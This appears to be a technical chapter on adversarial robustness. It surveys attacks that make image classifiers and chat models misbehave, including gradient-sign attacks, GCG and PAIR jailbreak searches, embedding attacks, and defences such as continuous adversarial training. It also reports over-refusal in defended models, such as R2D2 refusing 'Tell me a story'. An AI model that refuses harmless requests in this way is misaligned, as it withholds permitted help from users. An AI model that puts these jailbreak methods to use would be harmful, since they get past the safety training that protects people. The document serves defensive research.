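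An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of about that size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why classifiers don't. They started with a linear model, which gives an image x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights. Adding a change η to the image changes the score by w·η. If no value may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from

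η = ε·sign(w)

which raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. With n values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

w·η = εmn

If m is 0.01 and each value moves by one grid step, the score rises by 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9, with a typical value contributing only 0.00004. If the score is the log-odds of a label, this increase can raise the label's probability from 5% to 95%.

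The changes add up because they all move the score in the same direction. If each value moved one step up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by only εm√n, or 0.015. The growth with n depends on the weights. If the weight vector's length stays at 1 as the image gets larger, m shrinks as 1/√n and the deliberate change grows only as ε√n.

For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

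η = ε·sign(∇L)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that small changes to an image can fool networks because designers build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. In one example, a change equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed how GoogLeNet classified a photo. The paper's error rates come from much larger changes. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when each pixel value moved by 0.25, or about 64 grid steps.

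### When a grid gets in the way

A grid obstructs a gradient search when its steps are long compared with the distance over which the loss is nearly linear. Suppose the loss initially falls at rate s in some direction, and its slope changes at rate c. By the curvature formula given earlier for token replacements, a move in that direction lowers the loss only if it is shorter than 2s/c. If the grid's shortest step is longer than that, any step in that direction raises the loss. For the earlier example loss, −x + 2x², the limit is 0.5 when x starts at 0. The table shows the effect of one step from x = 0 on grids of different coarseness.

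| Levels from 0 to 1 | Step | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| 16 | 0.067 | −0.067 | −0.058 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

All four grids are finite, but only the last one makes the gradient point the wrong way.

Pixels are at the fine end of this range. Changing every value in a mid-grey picture by one step moves the picture, as a vector, by 0.8% of its length. Replacing one token in a 20-token prompt with its nearest neighbour moves the input by about 26% of its length, at the neighbour distance typical of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the loss stays nearly linear over different distances in different models.

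The shape of the grid also matters. An attacker can change each pixel value independently, and so can follow the sign of the gradient in all 150,528 coordinates. Choosing a token sets every coordinate of the embedding at once, and few of the available tokens give a change in a direction that matches the gradient. In this respect the pixel grid resembles the grid of values that a number format can represent, not the token grid.

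### Attacks that disappear when saved

Attacks on images also have to round their results to valid inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that treats pixel values as continuous, then rounds them to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding rarely affects the success of an attack that changes each value by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper's own attack makes much smaller changes, so rounding can weaken the result. If it weakens the result too much, the attack repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time.

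Many other tools did not account for the problem. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that 14 had lower success rates after the results were converted into valid images. For eight tools, the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, in some cases from 100% to 10%. If an attack changes every value by less than half a step, rounding restores the original image. Tools that look for the smallest possible change are therefore probably the most affected.

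Only one of the 14 tools, the sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, could avoid the loss through its settings. This is expected because a change of exactly one or two steps per value lands on the grid and needs no rounding. Bu and colleagues also wrote a search that uses no gradients and tries only whole pixel values, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time on handwritten digits and photographs. Valid images that fool the classifier therefore existed, and the other tools failed because of how they searched.

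### Defences that coarsen the input

A coarser grid might stop attackers even if a fine one doesn't. The simplest such defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, such as 8 instead of 256, before the classifier receives it. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) proposed a more elaborate version that replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, because they exceed the first six thresholds (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6). Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, and the encoding was meant to break the linear behaviour that he and his colleagues had blamed for classifiers' vulnerability to attack.

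Buckman et al. reported raising the best accuracy under attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The gain on handwritten digits was smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

The encoding jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so ordinary gradients can't pass through it. Buckman et al. had tested it with an attack designed for the discrete codes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, instead used a generalisation of the straight-through estimator. They ran the classifier forwards with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 when each value can change by up to 0.031, or about eight steps.

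| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, worked better without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model with the encoding had trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

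A defence that leaves attackers without useful gradients is an example of gradient masking. It makes inputs that fool the model harder to find, but they may still exist, as they did here. Both attacks were allowed the same change and differed only in how they searched for it. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly. They also defeated the simpler defence of rounding pixels to fewer levels, using a gradient that ignored the rounding.

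In the original tests of thermometer encoding, an attack that used the encoded model's gradients left its accuracy at 80%, while images made to fool a different model, without those gradients, cut it to 67%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the gradient attack must have been failing. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this failure, such as random sampling that finds adversarial inputs the gradient attack missed, or an attack that doesn't improve when it is allowed to make larger changes.

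Their attack on thermometer encoding worked much less well when they used the smooth ramp in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Relaxations for text have a similar weakness, the rounding gap.

### Why handwritten digits are an exception

Coarse rounding does protect some classifiers. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel in images of handwritten digits to black or white. The classifier had good accuracy and was substantially more robust. For such data, they could also prove that no change within a given limit would alter the classifier's answer. Rounding helped little on colour photographs and traffic signs.

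The difference comes from where the pixel values lie. In the digits, nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, and the rounding threshold is 0.5. An attack that moves each value by 0.3, the size Chen and colleagues tested, raises a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0.

Pixel values in photographs fall across the whole range. When they are rounded to 8 levels, neighbouring levels are 1/7, or about 0.143, apart. Suppose the values are evenly spread and the attacker raises each by 0.031 before rounding. About 22% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of these jumps by 0.143. The average change is 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore doesn't reduce the attack's expected effect on a linear model.

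Chen and colleagues also tried levels fitted to the data. For example, if one class of one-pixel images lies near 0.6 and the other near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 merges them, but levels at 0.6 and 1 keep them apart. The defence still failed on complex images, because widely spaced levels discard information the classifier needs, while closely spaced levels leave many pixels near a border between levels.

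Token embeddings are more like the digits, because most lie far from their nearest neighbour. Rounding every incoming vector to the nearest token would erase small perturbations of real embeddings, but it would not stop an attacker who replaces whole tokens.

### Text and images compared

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attackers could make chat models produce output that their safety training discourages. Attacks through text mostly failed. This could have meant that the models were robust or that the searches were poor, so Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had a solution. They tried huge numbers of short texts on GPT-2 until one made it produce a very unlikely token, then ran two gradient-based searches for any text with the same effect.

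| Search | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA, a token search | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax method described earlier | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force had solved every case, so the searches had missed solutions that existed. The same pattern is a warning sign of gradient masking, but here nobody had added a defence, and the obstacle was the discreteness of the tokens.

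Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. Optimising the picture worked every time on all four versions they tested. They conjectured that better text searches would achieve similar results on models that accept only text.

The two experiments used different models and targets as well as different kinds of input. An image also gives an attacker far more information to change. An 8-bit image of 150,528 values holds about 1.2 million bits, compared with roughly 310 for 20 GPT-2 tokens. The advantage of images may come partly from this extra control and partly from gradients that are easier to follow.

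Token searches have improved since 2023. Researchers have used GCG, the shortlist method described earlier, to get past the safety training of text-only chat models, as Carlini and colleagues expected. Text is still harder to optimise than images were. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, even the best search forced three random tokens only about half the time. These tests differ from the 2023 ones, so they don't measure how much of the gap has closed.

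### Images turned into tokens

Most models that read pictures use an encoder that outputs continuous vectors. An image tokeniser adds a step, replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a finite list called a codebook. TiTok, for instance, turns a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. This reduces the picture from about 1.6 million bits to 1,664.

Unlike ordinary language models, these models round vectors to the nearest token, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. If rounding were enough to stop gradient attacks, it should stop them here.

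Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that snapping image inputs to discrete tokens doesn't prevent gradient-based attacks. They attacked whole systems by ignoring the snapping step when they computed gradients. The table shows accuracy when each pixel value can change by up to two or four grid steps.

| System | Task | Original images | Two steps | Four steps |
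|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes | 67.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FuseLIP, which uses TiTok | Sorting photographs into 10 classes | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| A language model that uses UniTok | Answering questions about pictures | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

An attacker can also work on the tokeniser alone, without the rest of the model or even the codebook. This attack looks for the small change δ that moves the encoder's vectors hᵢ as far as possible before snapping:

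maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The attack also reduced UniTok's accuracy on the 1,000 classes to 0% with two steps. It was much weaker against FuseLIP, which still classified 70.5% of the 10-class photographs correctly. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead moved the vectors towards those of another picture, the language model described that picture.

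The codebook offers little protection because the encoder amplifies small pixel changes enough to move its vectors into the regions of other tokens. In the larger version of FuseLIP, successful two-step attacks changed 122.8 of the 128 tokens on average, but unsuccessful ones changed 118.3, so changing tokens isn't enough to change the answer. Many of the new tokens may have been close substitutes for the old ones, whereas replacing over 90% of the words in a text would rarely preserve its meaning.

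Choosing the strongest attack by how far the vectors moved before snapping also worked better than choosing by the distance between the snapped vectors. With four steps, the first rule lowered FuseLIP's accuracy to 37.6%, while the second lowered it to 49.0%. A continuous measure is less risky here than in a text search because the attacker only needs a valid picture, and the model does the snapping itself.

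Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the encoders to give attacked pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals, leaving the codebook unchanged. With one setting, this training raised UniTok's accuracy on 1,000 classes under a two-step attack from 0% to 40.3%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67.3% to 58.3%.

They report that the attack on the tokeniser alone then changed almost none of TiTok's tokens. They conclude that the new encoders are stable, but this holds only for that attack. With the same setting, a four-step attack on the whole of FuseLIP still cut its accuracy on the 10-class photographs from 89.6% to 48.8%. The rest of FuseLIP receives only tokens, so the stronger attack must have changed them.

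## What discreteness means for training and testing robust models

Training a language model on slightly perturbed embeddings can make it harder to attack through text, even though no text could produce those vectors. This training takes little compute and protects well against attacks that search for tokens, but much less reliably against rephrased requests. Testing the model's robustness is harder than training it, because a failed search for adversarial text may only mean that the search was weak, and a successful attack on the embeddings doesn't show that any text would have the same effect.

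### Why defenders train on vectors

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, needs fresh attacks throughout because the weights keep changing. *MixAT* (2025) tested a version that generated all its attacks once, on the original model. After training, at least one attack succeeded against Llama3-8B on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when training generated new attacks throughout.

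Generating new token attacks during training takes a lot of compute. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculated the compute needed for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attacks found by the shortlist search GCG. R2D2 saves time by running only five search steps per example before each weight update. With 512 candidates per step, that still takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes.

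"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" proposes continuous adversarial training, which replaces the token search with ten gradient steps on the embedding vectors, requiring 10 forward and 10 backward passes. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, though R2D2's batches were four times as large. Over a full training run, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes and continuous training needed 234,000.

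### The objective and one training step

The standard objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the token embeddings of a training example and δᵢ for the change to the i-th embedding. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the limit ε that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

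For chat models, Xhonneux and colleagues aim the inner search at a particular unwanted answer h:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The weights then minimise

−log p(s | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(a | q)

where s is a refusal and q is an ordinary question with a good answer a. The last term is there because a model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. A training step works as follows:

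1. Take a batch of 64 examples, of which one in eight is a request that the model should refuse. Look up the embeddings of those requests and set δ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of log p(h) with respect to δ, and move every coordinate by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If any δᵢ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
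4. Hold δ fixed, compute the three terms and update the weights.

If each of δᵢ's 4,096 coordinates moved by 0.0001 ten times in the same direction, δᵢ would have a length of 0.064, and a limit of 0.05 would shorten it by about a fifth.

The term for h has no lower limit because log p(h) has none. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the terms for h and s once they pass a set threshold.

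### Small perturbations and distant tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε at 0.05 to 0.3 times the average length of the token embeddings, depending on the model. Even a perturbation of 0.3 would usually leave a vector closest to its own token, since the border of a typical nearest-token region in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about 0.58 away on the same scale. It is therefore not obvious why learning to handle these perturbations should help a model resist an attacker who changes the text.

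*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* is an extreme case because its perturbations changed no nearest tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, they moved each token's vector by an average of between 0.0013 and 0.0075. Even the vector closest to changing its nearest token was more similar to that token than to any other, by 0.07 in cosine similarity. Yet training on such perturbations raised the model's average score under five kinds of attack from 37.5 to 43.2, and its score without attacks from 55.2 to 55.9. Only one of the five attacks changed real words, so the average is weak evidence about robustness to text attacks.

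A rough calculation suggests how small perturbations could prepare a model for distant tokens. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the loss is linear, and its gradient has length G at each position. Moving every vector by 0.05 straight along the gradient changes the loss by

20 × 0.05 × G = G

Replacing a token moves its vector more than 20 times as far as the small perturbation does, but in a direction barely aligned with the gradient. If about 130,000 token embeddings pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best of them would have a component of 4.44/64, or 0.07, along the gradient. The best single replacement would then change the loss by about 0.07G, so matching the small perturbation would take about 14 such replacements.

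The calculation ignores curvature, which makes the same linear formula unreliable for real token replacements. Real gradients may also favour some tokens more than random directions would. But the calculation shows that a perturbation over a small distance can still have a large effect, because the optimiser can move in any direction.

### A theory from in-context learning

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a more formal explanation. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's simplified setting, the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ and the hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt. The model must predict y for a new x. It has a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and an embedding matrix that multiplies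 each x.

Training perturbs each embedded example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker changes the last M examples before the embedding step, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training with larger perturbations lowers the bound for a given embedding matrix. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why training on vectors protects against attacks through text.

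That conclusion goes too far, because lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The proof also assumes a model that starts from special weights and minimises a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself. And the effect of ε is tiny unless ε is comparable to the smallest singular value, σ_min. If σ_min is 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 increases the denominator by 0.0006%.

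The larger problem is that the attacker in this theory can make changes of any size up to ρ, so there are no gaps between inputs. The proof does not cover tokens represented as one-hot vectors, because it assumes that inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution. Setting ρ to √2, the distance between any two different one-hot vectors, would allow every possible token replacement but would not fix this mismatch. The theory therefore supports the idea that robustness carries over from embeddings to inputs, but it leaves out the discreteness that makes this surprising.

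The bound is also smaller when the largest singular values are not too large and the smallest are not too small. Fu and Wang turned this into a training method by adding a penalty on the spread of the singular values:

β × Σᵢ(σᵢ − average σ)²

They tested it on six models with ε = 0.05. In the table, "attack success" is the share of attempts in which GCG obtained a harmful answer. The preference rate is how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model, so 50% means equal quality. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after continuous training, then after continuous training with the penalty.

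| Model | Attack success | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

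Continuous training made every model more robust to this token attack, but the answers got worse, drastically so for Mistral-7B. The penalty improved the answers of two models and worsened those of the other four. Fu and Wang see a better trade-off overall, but their runs with the penalty also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. That change alone could keep a model more useful but make it somewhat less robust. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no clear effect on the two models they tried. The experiments are therefore good evidence for continuous training but only weak evidence that singular values matter.

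### How far the protection carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues found the same transfer two years earlier. They tested each model on 40 requests that it should refuse, using GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewording the request. The conversation score is out of 10.

| Model | GCG success, before and after | PAIR success, before and after | Conversation score, before and after |
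|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

The gains came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini on the same kind of data without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. With only one gradient step per example, a variant of the method cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

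Protection against rewording was much less consistent. GCG only adds tokens to the request, whereas a rewording can replace every token, so small perturbations around the original request may be far from the reworded one in embedding space.

Training on real tokens did not solve this either. The R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B resisted GCG completely, but PAIR still succeeded on 60% of requests (40% according to the paper's text). R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story", although it would tell one if asked politely. The requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse that phrasing as well as the content. Testers can miss this problem on standard exams because they often give the questions without chat formatting. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and the continuously trained Zephyr refused 217, while the original model answered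 them all.

*MixAT* combines the two kinds of training. It first rewords a request, then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded text, so that the model trains on

x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Half of the training batches use reworded requests, and the rest use perturbed versions of the originals. The table compares this mix with training on only one kind of change. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests for which at least one of seven tests, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

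| Model and training | Rewording | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 45% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Perturbed vectors only | 30% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Reworded text only | 2.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Both | 0% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 60% | 70% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed vectors only | 27.5% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42% |
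| Reworded text only | 35% | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Both | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Training on vectors that no text can produce gave a lot of protection against the strange token sequences found by the token search, while training on fluent rewordings gave none. Perturbing the reworded text also worked better than alternating between unperturbed rewordings and perturbed originals. Alternating left Llama3-8B with a 37.5% success rate for any attack.

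The combined method made Llama3-8B refuse far too often, rejecting 60% of harmless requests that testers had chosen to resemble harmful ones. Some of the robustness may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. But this tendency can't explain all of it, because training on vectors alone caused nearly as many of these refusals and left the model far more vulnerable.

Adding real token attacks to a tenth of the training data lowered GCG's success rate on Llama3-8B from 22.5% to 2.5%, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 15%. It also raised the estimated training cost from $8 to $64. Training on continuous perturbations is cheaper and provides most of the robustness, but it doesn't fully replace training on token attacks.

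A model that fails on 7% of requests would still pass all 40 about one time in 20, so a measured failure rate of 0% does not prove that the model never fails. The result can also depend on chance in how the model samples its answers. In a test that drew ten answers per request from Llama3-8B, more random sampling left the average failure rate nearly unchanged but made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

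### Weak search as protection

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) argues that simple defences, such as a filter that rejects suspicious prompts, are more useful for language models than they were for images, because text optimisers are weak and need a lot of compute. An attacker who knows about an image filter can usually include it in the loss and use gradients to evade it. With text, the attacker needs tokens that produce the unwanted answer and also pass the filter, and finding tokens that do the first may already be hard.

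A GCG search of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step takes about 257,000 passes through the model. Training against such attacks takes the defender more computation than attacking takes the attacker. R2D2 had to update an attack for 32 requests in each of 2,000 training steps, and the whole run used as many passes as about 640 full searches. An attacker may need only one text that works, and can then reuse it.

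A failed search doesn't show that no harmful text exists. In Carlini and colleagues' brute-force tests, described earlier, gradient-based searches usually missed solutions that did exist. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that most defences for neural networks have failed under later tests, often against attacks that already existed when the defence appeared. They warn that this pattern could repeat with language models. As an example, they tested a newly published text defence whose guarantee assumed that one part of the prompt stayed fixed. They dropped that assumption and got past the defence in less than a day with an existing search, although they show only a single case.

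In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to each defence overcame most of the 12 defences they tested.

Both sides can be right about the present. A search that takes a lot of compute does deter some attackers, and a filter that forces them to search longer has some value. But the protection lasts only until someone publishes a better optimiser, and nobody can predict when that will happen. It also works only against attackers who use an optimiser. PAIR, which needs no gradients, succeeded on 77.5% of requests against the continuously trained Mistral-7B.

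### What an embedding attack measures

Attacking the vectors directly avoids the weakness of text search. Every token sequence is also a sequence of vectors, so for inputs of the same length

lowest loss with any vectors ≤ lowest loss with real tokens ≤ loss that a token search finds

A token search can therefore underestimate how vulnerable a model is to text attacks, and an attack on the embedding vectors can overestimate it. The true risk from text lies between the two estimates, and the rounding gap shows that they can be far apart.

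When a model's weights are public, an attacker can give it any input vectors, so the lowest loss over all vectors is the worst case. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama2-7b-chat with no limit on how far the vectors could move, and succeeded on every request in their test set. Their search was several orders of magnitude faster than token attacks of the time. The researchers question whether any defence could protect open models from such attacks.

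Continuous adversarial training doesn't protect a model against embedding attacks of unlimited size. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such attacks on all their trained models, and the loss fell to zero every time. This is unsurprising, since Fort found that a single freely chosen vector can control dozens of output tokens. Because every model fails this test, it can't show which one is safer behind a text-only service. Comparing how far the vectors have to move for the attack to succeed may still be informative.

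A limit of ε makes such comparisons possible, and the trained models resisted limited attacks better than the originals. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a model's loss under continuous attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG, and they suggest testing with continuous attacks as a substitute that takes less compute. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect if that correlation came from only four data points.

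The chain of inequalities also fails under this limit, because no other text lies within ε of the original tokens. A limited attack can therefore underestimate the risk from text as well as overestimate it. For example, after Qwen2.5-32B was trained against limited vector perturbations, at least one text attack still succeeded on 82.5% of requests.

An unlimited attack could also, in principle, give the most reassuring result, because if no vectors could produce a harmful answer, no text of the same length could either. A failed gradient search would not establish this, since gradient masking might have caused the failure. Xhonneux and colleagues used the unlimited attack to check for gradient masking. The attack drove the loss to zero on every trained model, so the gradients were still usable, and the models' resistance to smaller perturbations was probably not an artefact of a broken search.
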